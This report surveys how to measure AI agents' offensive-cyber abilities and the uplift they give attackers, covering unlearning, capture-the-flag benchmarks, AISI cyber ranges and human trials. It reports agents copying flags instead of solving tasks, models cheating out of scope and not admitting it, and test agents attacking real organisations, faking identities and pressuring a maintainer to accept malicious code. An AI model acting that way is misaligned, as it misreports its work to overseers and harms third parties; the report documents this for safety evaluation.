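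Exploiting a weakness draws on the same abilities. An exploit is a program or an input that makes other software misbehave in a chosen way. The first attempt often fails, so its author reads the error, works out what went wrong and tries again. A French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029 used Claude to develop and debug an exploit for an undocumented flaw in one session, with a test environment to run it in. The exploit worked on at least four victims' websites.

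The clearest evidence that coding skill carries over to finding vulnerabilities comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train it on security tasks. Yet Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and attributes this ability to its skill at agentic coding and reasoning. One of the flaws was 16 years old, and automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting it. The model probably found it by understanding what the code was meant to do, a skill that good programmers also need.

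The same pattern soon appeared at OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that the company's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on the institute's cyberattack tests. The institute regards such skills as a by-product of general gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

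This is good evidence, but it is not a controlled experiment. Both models improved in many ways at once. Their pretraining data must also have included a great deal about security, even if nobody trained Mythos Preview on security tasks afterwards. Nobody has published a comparison of two frontier models that differ only in whether their training data included text about attacks, so it is unclear how much of the skill comes from programming and how much from such text.

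### Withholding the skill

Given that uncertainty, one could instead propose removing only the knowledge that is specific to attacks. Researchers have tried this at different points in training.

Unlearning trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) applied it to offensive cybersecurity. The model did much worse on questions about that subject, while its general knowledge and its answers about ordinary computing changed little. However, the test measured only answers to questions, and an agent that cannot recall a technique may still look it up or find a weakness by reading the code it has access to.

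Unlearning also tends not to last. A capability acquired in pretraining is extremely hard to remove, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). Glarou and Jaggi point out in *DETER* (2026) that further training can rapidly restore what a model has unlearned. This is a serious problem for models whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can do that training, but it matters less for models that customers can reach only through the developer.

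Removing the unwanted material before pretraining gives more durable results. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters and reports that the suppression was robust even in tests with up to 10,000 steps of further training intended to undo it. Glarou and Jaggi went a step further. In ordinary training, an algorithm repeatedly changes the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss $L$, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. They alternated this with steps that raise the loss on unwanted texts:

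$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{wanted}}(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{unwanted}}(\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest and $\eta$ sets the size of each step. In a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the missing knowledge as after filtering alone.

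Glarou and Jaggi's results are impressive, but they concern medical knowledge, and offensive security is a harder case. A developer can leave medical articles out of the training data without making the model a worse programmer. The same is true of some security texts, such as a guide to a particular attack. But much other security knowledge appears in bug reports, software manuals and explanations of how to fix a flaw, which programmers also need. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* cites earlier work which found that unwanted passages often appeared in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents also removed good data. Filtering smaller pieces of text may reduce this loss, but it would not remove an ability that the model learns from writing and repairing ordinary code.

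While training Claude Opus 4.7, a commercial model, Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" its cyber capabilities, according to the announcement reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*. The model still improved greatly at programming, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged from Anthropic's own test results that its cyber ability was similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6.

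If that reading is correct, programming improved while hacking stayed about the same, which counts against the strongest claim, that the two skills cannot be separated. But Anthropic described the effort only as an experiment, and outsiders can't tell how much of the difference it caused because they have no version of Opus 4.7 trained without it.

A developer that holds a model's skill at its previous level also does not remove that skill. The attackers in the cyber operations described in Anthropic's September report used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no use of its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes, in these operations. To stop attackers like these, a developer would have to reduce a model's abilities well below the level they already use.

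Withholding these abilities from a model would also deny them to defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the organisations in Project Glasswing because a model that can find a weakness can help the software's owner repair it. Withholding seems most promising for narrow knowledge that few legitimate users need. It is much less promising for reading unfamiliar code, finding mistakes and testing their consequences, which make up most of what people want from a coding agent.

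## Measuring what agents can do in offensive security

A developer who wants to limit a model's hacking ability first has to measure it. Researchers usually give an agent a system to break into and record whether it succeeds. Some tests use a single, deliberately vulnerable program, while others imitate a company's whole network. A success shows that the agent has the ability, provided it solved the task the way the test intended. A failure is harder to interpret, because the agent may have lacked the skill, reached its spending limit, had poor tools or refused the task.

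### Capture-the-flag sets

Many tests use capture-the-flag exercises because a program can score them by comparing the agent's answer with the hidden flag. InterCode-CTF contains 100 exercises from picoCTF, a student competition, and the agent works on them at a command line. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-4 solved 40 of the exercises in an early test. In the paper's own experiment with six recent models, the median model found the flag in 79% of runs.

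Cybench is harder. Its 39 exercises come from four competitions and cover subjects such as cryptography, websites and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave agents a command line, Python and three chances to submit each flag. Each model tried every exercise three times, for a total of 117 runs per model, and could spend at most $2.10 per run.

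| Model | Runs solved (%) | Runs refused, out of 117 | Cost per solved exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1 | 7 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4 | 0 | $1.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5 | 10 | $1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2 | 5 | $3.18 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8 | 39 | $1.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4 | 106 | $0.42 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0 | 117 | none solved |

The refusals include blocks by the companies' own filters, so the table does not show how often the models themselves declined. Cybench has become too easy to rank the best models. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of 117 runs, or 110, and the other seven were refusals, so it never failed an exercise for lack of skill. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all 11 runs it did not refuse, although these may have been the milder ones.

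A high score on such a set shows only that the agent can find and use a planted weakness when someone points it at the right program. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) removed some of this help by putting 40 vulnerable web services into one environment without telling the agents what the services were or where the weaknesses lay. Gemini 3 Pro found 11 correct flags, and the other five models found between five and eight. Rani and colleagues argue that single-target tests overestimate an agent's reasoning because they contain few dead ends. But each agent also had a fixed budget for every service, and the six models were older than most of those in the table, so the need to choose targets explains only part of the low scores.

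The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on its own set of narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. The lowest level suits someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the highest, expert level usually requires ten or more years of experience. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview completed expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

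### Flags without an attack

An agent can submit a correct flag without breaking into anything. It may have found the flag in a file the organisers left exposed, remembered it from training or looked up a published solution. In August 2026 Milner and colleagues published a study of how agents had obtained their flags. They ran the six models on 240 exercises from four sets, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF, and recorded every tool call and its result. Two language models from different companies then examined each record. A flag counted as the product of an executed attack only if the agent had exploited the target before the flag first appeared.

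The agents recovered 1,056 flags, 72.9% of them after executing an attack. For another 10.9%, human reviewers confirmed that the agent had worked out the answer by reasoning, a legitimate way to solve some puzzles. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. This unsupported share was 31.0% on Cybench and 8.6% on CTFTiny, a smaller set.

In one run, an agent could not download the program it was supposed to examine. It remarked that the exercise was "well-known" and gave the correct flag anyway. In another, the agent could not reach the target, so it found the organisers' solution online and copied the flag. However, only 17 of the unsupported flags came from memory or outside sources, while 151 had been visible to the agent. The main problem was therefore poorly built exercises, which organisers can repair.

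Counting only executed attacks lowered every model's score by 17 to 23% and changed the models' ranking. It is sometimes hard to judge whether a solution was genuine, because the same command may be part of a proper analysis or may happen to reveal an exposed flag. Security researchers who checked a sample without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that a solution was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that it did not demonstrate an attack.

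Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, may affect scores more on older exercise sets. Milner and colleagues cite CTFusion, a study in which agents solved 14.4% of exercises in a reused public set but 6.3% in live competitions, though the live exercises may have been harder. With web search, one agent's score in the study rose from about 13% to 24%, and several of its flags came from public solutions.

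Agents also attempt actions outside a test's scope, which AISI calls cheating. Every model AISI tested in its cyber evaluations did this, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the share of runs with such attempts ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and more capable models did not clearly cheat more often. Cheating can make an agent look better at a particular skill than it is. An intruder can use any way into a victim's network, whether or not it takes that skill, but a shortcut that exists only because a test was badly built is not evidence of what an agent could do on a real network.

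### Known flaws in real software

Puzzles differ from the software that companies use, so some researchers build tests from real vulnerabilities. CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit web application flaws listed in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. BountyBench uses real software whose makers offered money for reports of flaws. According to Kassianik and colleagues, its tasks include finding, exploiting and repairing a flaw, and each task has a dollar value.

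Success on these tests is better evidence of what an agent can do against real software than a flag captured in a puzzle. It is weaker evidence that an agent can find new flaws, because descriptions of known flaws are public and a model may have read them in training. This limitation matters less for misuse, because an intruder can use a published flaw against any organisation that has not yet installed the patch, whether the model worked out the exploit or remembered it.

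### AISI's cyber ranges

Unlike the tests described so far, a cyber range shows whether an agent can carry out a long intrusion in which each step depends on earlier ones. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a company's network with about 20 computers in four separate parts. The agent starts inside the network without credentials. It has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, move from one part of the network to another and finally reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run ends after 100 million tokens, and AISI records how many steps the agent completed and whether it finished the attack.

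In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in three of ten runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished six of ten runs. GPT-5.5 finished three of ten, although The Decoder had earlier reported two.

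Ten runs leave a lot of uncertainty about an agent's true success rate. Statisticians express this as a confidence interval. The Wilson interval suits small samples. If $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs, $n$ the number of runs and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, the interval runs between the two values of

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

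For three successes in ten, this gives

$$\frac{0.300+0.192\pm 0.343}{1.384} \approx 0.11 \text{ and } 0.60$$

| Model on The Last Ones | Runs finished | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |

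The older version of Mythos Preview finished three of 10 runs and the newer version finished six of 10, and their intervals overlap widely. If both were equally good, chance alone would split the nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The newer version may well be better, and AISI has other evidence for this, but these runs do not establish it. Reliably distinguishing true rates of 30% and 60% would take about 40 runs of each version. AISI gives a cost of roughly $85 for a full run with Claude Opus 4.6, so 40 runs with that model would cost about $3,400.

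A single genuine success in ten runs proves that the model can complete the whole attack without human help, even if its exact success rate is unknown. But a model that fails all ten could still have a true success rate of more than a quarter. An attacker can also try again. At a success rate of 30%, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts is $1-0.7^5$, or about 83%.

AISI points out that its ranges lack active defenders and much of the defensive software that companies use, and that agents face no penalty for actions that would normally raise an alarm. Agents can therefore keep retrying on this range, whereas on a real network the first failed attempt might lead an administrator to shut them out. For this reason, AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone has given it access to the network. AISI plans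 to add defenders to its ranges, partly because undefended ones will soon be too easy to tell the best models apart.

A second AISI range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control industrial machinery. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished the range. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the industrial ones, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack machinery. The newer version finished the range in three of ten runs.

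In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model solved all the single-skill challenges in network attack simulation, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 94%. In vulnerability research and exploitation, Astra solved 100% and Sol 85%. But on challenges that required evading detection, Astra succeeded only 52% of the time, about the same as Sol. Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Evasion seems to improve more slowly than the other skills, so results from undefended ranges probably overstate what an agent could do against a well-defended organisation.

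### Models that anyone can download

AISI has also run its tests on models with public weights. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow tasks as the best commercial models released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025 AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 on that range, but a full run cost only about $1.19.

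AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has few ranges. It also cannot tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the security skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long task. Neither of the two models had yet needed to match the large improvement that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the gap could widen again.

### Time horizons

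Pass rates on different tests are hard to compare, and they stop being informative once a model solves every task. A time horizon measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete at a chosen success rate, based on how long a human expert would need. AISI estimates time horizons from its narrow tasks, using a success rate of 80% and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

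A common way to calculate a horizon is to fit a curve to the agent's results. If $t$ is the human time for a task, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b\log_2 t)}}, \qquad t_{80} = 2^{(a-\ln 4)/b}$$

where $a$ reflects the agent's overall ability, $b$ how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer, and $t_{80}$ is the 80% horizon. The calculation needs some failures. An agent that solves nearly everything, including the longest tasks, provides no information about where its success would begin to fall.

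AISI measures progress by fitting an exponential trend to the horizons of the best models over time. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, it grows by a factor of $2^{12/d}$ in a year. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, or a factor of about 2.8 a year. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. A 16-minute horizon would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and 94 minutes at the faster one.

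Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks are now too short to tell. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and also solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. The time horizons estimated for these models are therefore closer to lower bounds than to measurements.

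The human times are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest, and it has few timings for the longest tasks. Its trend also depends on a small number of models, though the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out. Such checks cannot show whether the tasks as a whole suit language models better than real intrusions do.

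Other groups have found similar rates of growth. AISI used data from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, to calculate that horizons for software engineering have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research tested offensive security with the help of ten professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus put the horizons of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex at about three hours at a 50% success rate, so this figure cannot be compared directly with AISI's 80% horizons. The rough agreement makes fast growth hard to doubt, but the three sources share a method and some models, so they are not fully independent.

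### How budgets, scaffolds and partial credit change a score

An agent's score depends on how much the tester lets it spend. DeepSeek v4 Flash would have solved 76.1% of the Cybench runs if Kassianik and colleagues had stopped it at $0.80, compared with 86.4% at $2.10. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, concludes that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. AISI's later work, described in *More compute, more capability*, shows that raising the limit also changes how fast the best models appear to improve. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* reports that success rates rose by up to 25% and that newer models gained the most.

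AISI keeps the token limit for its time horizons at 2.5 million so that new and old models face the same conditions. That is a fortieth of what an agent may use on The Last Ones, so the horizons are useful for tracking a trend but understate what a well-funded attacker could get from the same model.

The scaffold can matter even more than the budget. In the experiment by Milner and colleagues, the median model recovered the flag in only 36% of Cybench runs, with a spending limit of $3 per attempt. Two of the six models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored 94% and 76% in the tests by Kassianik and colleagues, which had a lower spending limit. The studies used different scaffolds, and in at least one Cybench run that Milner and colleagues describe, the agent could not connect to its target. Neither study isolates the cause of the difference, but a reader who saw only the 36% figure would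 badly underestimate these models.

In its advice on interpreting pass rates, AISI warns that an agent may improve with better tools or instructions, and that bugs in a test can stop it from solving a task it could otherwise solve. Reading the records of runs, as well as counting successes, helps testers find such faults.

Human planning can raise an agent's score as well. Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, tested agents on lateral movement through a simulated company network. The agents completed more tasks when they followed an expert's plan than when they followed their own. They still failed often, partly because they wrote badly formed commands and mishandled credentials. A test of full autonomy may therefore underestimate what an agent can do when a skilled operator uses it. The operators of GTG-1002 had built this kind of human-planned structure around Claude.

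Some tests give agents partial credit for unfinished exercises. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) divided ten exercises into checkpoints taken from published solutions. A language model read the record of each run and marked the checkpoints the agent had reached. The best of ten models reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. In preliminary tests, no agent had obtained the final flag of any exercise, which requires full control of the target.

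These results look much worse than those on Cybench. One likely reason is that Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded models above a certain price, and so did not test the strongest available. Partial credit can also overstate an agent's progress. Early checkpoints, such as identifying a service, are often easy, so an agent that reaches a third of the checkpoints has not done a third of the damage. AISI's average step counts can mislead in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 completed half of the 32 steps on average, but never reached the database.

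### Why testers switch the safeguards off

The bottom rows of the Cybench table show results from tests that left a company's safeguards on. Claude Fable 5 scored zero because, in every run, either it refused or a filter blocked it before it had called a tool. In the same study, it earned 88% of the available points on defensive exercises in which agents investigated past attacks. Kassianik and colleagues rightly say that the zero does not show that the model lacks ability.

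AISI avoids this problem through agreements with developers that let it disable their cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block dangerous activity. Measuring ability this way is useful because an attacker may get around the safeguards, and a model with public weights may soon have the same skills without them. A developer also needs to know what its safeguards prevent before it can decide how strong they should be.

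But a result obtained this way does not show what a customer with an ordinary account could do. When Mythos Preview succeeded on The Last Ones, AISI had explicitly told it to attack, and it already had access to the network. An intruder would have had to obtain the model, get it to cooperate and find a way into the victim's network, and the score does not measure any of these steps.

A refusal rate from the same kind of test doesn't show how much of a model's ability an attacker can use either. Kassianik and colleagues ended a run at the first refusal they detected, whereas the intruder in the OALABS logs usually reworded his request and carried on. Fable 5's 117 refusals therefore show how it responds to a plain request for an exercise, but give little idea of how long it would keep refusing a persistent attacker. For public models without strong safeguards, the measured ability is close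 to what an attacker can actually use. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro showed little resistance in AISI's tests, and when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, it complied after a few repeated attempts.

### Tests that reached real people and organisations

Testing a capable agent with its safeguards off is also dangerous. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a capture-the-flag task on simulated networks and ran it 122 times. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models, says the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they had to leave alone. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so they could download tools.

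In ten of the runs, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Unusual traffic alerted AISI's security team on 28 July, about three days after the behaviour began, and the team stopped all the runs within an hour.

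The agents used an internet connection that AISI had given them, so they did not break out of its test environment. In some runs, faulty instructions led agents to believe they could solve the task only by going outside its scope. This explains part of the behaviour, but agents with correct instructions did the same. AISI had not expressly forbidden the agents to use the internet against people, as it had not thought this necessary for models whose developers had trained them to behave well.

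The incident is mixed evidence of ability. The agents planned and kept up a deception over many steps, which no capture-the-flag challenge or cyber range had required of them, but their most serious attempts failed against careful people. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided. It does not know how far the agents understood that their targets were real. Most of the actions came from one long effort by a single agent, so the 17 actions by Mythos 5 are not a reliable basis for estimating how often the model would act this way elsewhere.

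Two other cases that summer went further. OpenAI reported that its agents had probably carried out a July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests. These agents got into systems that were not built for exercises, which partly answers the objection that ranges are artificial. They also acted without a human intruder's direction, so the cases are better evidence of what agents can do than of how easily a criminal could make them do it.

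AISI now plans to restrict internet access on its ranges, monitor runs as they happen and check that every task has a permitted solution. Tighter limits may make a range less realistic, but testers can simulate outside targets. AISI did this for GPT-6 Astra and reported on 28 September that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

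## Measuring how much agents add to an attacker's ability

An agent that can break into a simulated network may still add little to what a given attacker can do. A skilled intruder might have got in without it, and an unskilled one might have done just as well with another company's model. Uplift is the difference the agent makes for the same attacker. If $Y$ is an outcome, such as the chance of reaching a company's customer data, then

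$$\text{uplift} = Y_{\text{with the agent}} - Y_{\text{with the best alternative}}$$

Uplift is measured against whatever the attacker would otherwise use, such as a search engine, an older model or an accomplice. Anthropic's September report uses a simpler definition: how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. That definition works for AI as a whole, but it can mislead a developer deciding how strictly one model should refuse, because it overstates how much refusing would reduce harm when another model would do nearly as well. Researchers use "uplift" in so many ways that the word specifies neither a study's design nor the quantity the study estimates, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a main term.

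### Why a benchmark score is not uplift

Anthropic considers gains in speed, scale and depth. Roughly, an attacker may work faster, reach more victims or get further into each victim's systems. An agent may also lower the skill an attack requires, which matters because more people could then attempt one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert breaks into a certain kind of network 90% of the time and needs 20 hours. With an agent, the expert succeeds 92% of the time and needs four hours. A novice never succeeds alone but succeeds 30% of the time with the same agent. The expert mainly saves time, enough to attack four more networks, while the novice gains a new ability. The agent's benchmark score is the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't use it to tell which gain an attacker would get.

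A capability may also add little because attackers don't use what it produces. *AI finds plenty of security flaws* (Joos, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 vulnerabilities made public in the first half of 2026 that people had found with AI help. Only 14 of them (1.3%) were confirmed to have been exploited, roughly the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. Project Glasswing produced more than 23,000 findings, which led to 126 published entries and one confirmed attack.

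These figures mostly cover reported flaws, so they reveal little about flaws that attackers find and keep secret. They show that a large increase in discoveries need not cause a similar increase in attacks. The median time from disclosure to first confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. AI may have contributed, but the count does not separate its effect from other causes.

### Randomized trials with people

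The most direct way to measure uplift is to randomly assign people to work with or without AI, so that the two groups should differ only in their access to it. Few such trials exist for offensive security. The main one from 2025 and 2026 is by the research organisation RAND, which AISI commissioned to study attackers below expert level.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that gave 157 participants three attack chains to complete between September 2025 and January 2026. Half had access to AI, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Access to AI generally had no statistically significant effect on whether participants completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, AI raised novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points and technical participants'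 rate by five. Hardly anyone completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

An insignificant result is not evidence of no effect, because the trial was small for this purpose. If half of the participants were novices, each group had about 39 of them. When about half of the people in each group succeed, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{39}+\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{39}} \approx \pm 22 \text{ percentage points}$$

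An observed gain of 18 points would then be compatible with a true gain of 40 points or none. The trial would have needed about 120 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 18 points. On the harder chains, even a much larger trial might have found no benefit, because a small one is hard to detect when nearly everyone fails.

Novices gained most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, and did not help equally at every step. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, although these differences were not significant either. Comparing only finishers can also understate the gain in speed if AI helps weaker participants finish when they would otherwise have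 given up, because their slow times then count against the AI group.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, describes further weaknesses of such trials. Volunteers with weak incentives can perform worse than real attackers, who may be highly motivated. Participants may share information, and people in the control group may use AI at home. If a fifth of the control group did so and gained as much as the AI group, a true uplift of 18 points would appear as about 14.

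### When the same challenges met newer agents

The trial's results were soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The researchers gave it simple instructions that required no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only when a process stopped responding. In the trial, participants with AI had used it as a chatbot, and most had failed the harder challenges even with eight hours to work on them.

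The gain for novices looks very large when the best alternative is a 2025 chatbot. If a novice has almost no chance of completing a challenge and an agent completes it nearly every time, the uplift on that challenge approaches 100 percentage points. The uplift from Claude Code might be small compared with another agent from April 2026.

The follow-up also had no randomized group of novices. RAND's own researchers ran the agent, and they knew that the challenges had solutions. In one case, a model saved time and money by building on progress another model had already made on the target, so not every result measures an attack from the start. The targets also had no active defenses. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve such challenges, and that many unpatched systems may soon be open to unskilled attackers, if they are not already. The first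 conclusion follows fairly directly from the experiment, but the second also depends on real unpatched systems resembling the challenges.

These were practice systems, and most developers want their models to help with those. The result therefore shows how little skill the work required, but not how often the same agent would have refused a novice who named a real victim.

### Who gains more, experts or novices?

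The RAND trial hints that novices gain more from AI, but a competition whose results appeared in March 2026 suggested the opposite. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports results from NeuroGrid, a three-day contest of 36 challenges run by the training company Hack The Box. The analysis compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. The AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall, and the elite ones up to 4.1 times as many, but less-skilled teams had weaker results.

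The teams chose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. An elite team that has built its own agents is probably unusual even among elite teams. Still, both patterns could be real. A novice on an easy task needs basic explanations, which a chatbot can provide. On a difficult task, someone has to notice when an agent is wasting time on a false lead, and an experienced team is better able to do that.

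AI errors can mislead or slow down even experienced people. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy: How Humans and AI Team Up in Reverse Engineering* (2025) reports that experts examining programs without the source code often followed a language model when it confidently suggested a vulnerability that did not exist. The paper compares this with METR's randomized trial of experienced programmers, who were 19% slower when they could use early-2025 AI tools, largely because they had to check and correct the output. Uplift can therefore be negative, at least for a time and on some tasks.

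There is especially little evidence about complete beginners. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) compared one novice using an agent framework with 29 people who had attempted a national security challenge. A study of one novice can show how a beginner works with an agent, but it can't be used to estimate an average effect.

### Comparing agents with professionals

Another approach is to give agents and human experts the same task. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) compared ten professionals with six existing agents and ARTEMIS, a scaffold that the researchers built to run many sub-agents and sort their findings. All were tested on a university's working network of about 8,000 computers. The agents were good at searching the network systematically and pursuing several weaknesses at once, but they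 reported more false findings than the professionals and struggled with graphical interfaces.

Some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. At those prices, the agent costs less per genuine weakness if it finds more than 30% as many per hour as the professional, because $18/60 = 0.30$. But somebody has to check its reports. Suppose, for illustration, that a professional at $60 an hour takes 15 minutes to check each one. If the agent produces two reports an hour, the full hourly cost is $18 + $30 = $48. If it produces three, the cost is $63, which is more than the professional's hourly rate.

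Lin and colleagues worked on a real network, which makes their comparison more realistic than most capture-the-flag results. But it measures whether an agent could replace a professional, and an attacker's gain may be quite different. A criminal can't hire an honest penetration tester for $60 an hour. Without an agent, the criminal may have to recruit an accomplice who wants a share of the money, in which case the agent saves more than a comparison of hourly rates would show, or may have no one to do the work.

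An agent working alone may also do worse than one working with a competent person. Mamun and colleagues' agents, for example, did better when they followed an expert's plan. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) used a design that can capture this difference. Contestants at a live event could work with an AI assistant, and four kinds of autonomous agent also attempted the challenges.

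### Expert estimates and risk models

Nobody can run a randomized trial of ransomware gangs. Researchers can instead ask experts how much AI would change each part of an attack and combine the answers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of attack at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management. In simplified form, their expected annual damage from one kind of attack is

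$$R = N \times F \times P \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $F$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage from a success. They estimated these values without AI, then asked how the values would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench.

The formula shows how modest gains can combine. Suppose AI increases the number of attackers by 20%, attempts by 20%, the chance of success by 30% and the damage by 10%. Then

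$$\frac{R_{\text{AI}}}{R} = 1.2 \times 1.2 \times 1.3 \times 1.1 \approx 2.06$$

Expected damage doubles, although no single factor has changed much. Errors multiply too, so if each of the four estimates were 1.5 times its true value, the result would be about five times too high.

For one of the nine kinds of attack, nine security experts made estimates, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes this version of the Delphi process, in which each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval. To produce estimates on a larger scale, Murray and colleagues also had language models act as experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

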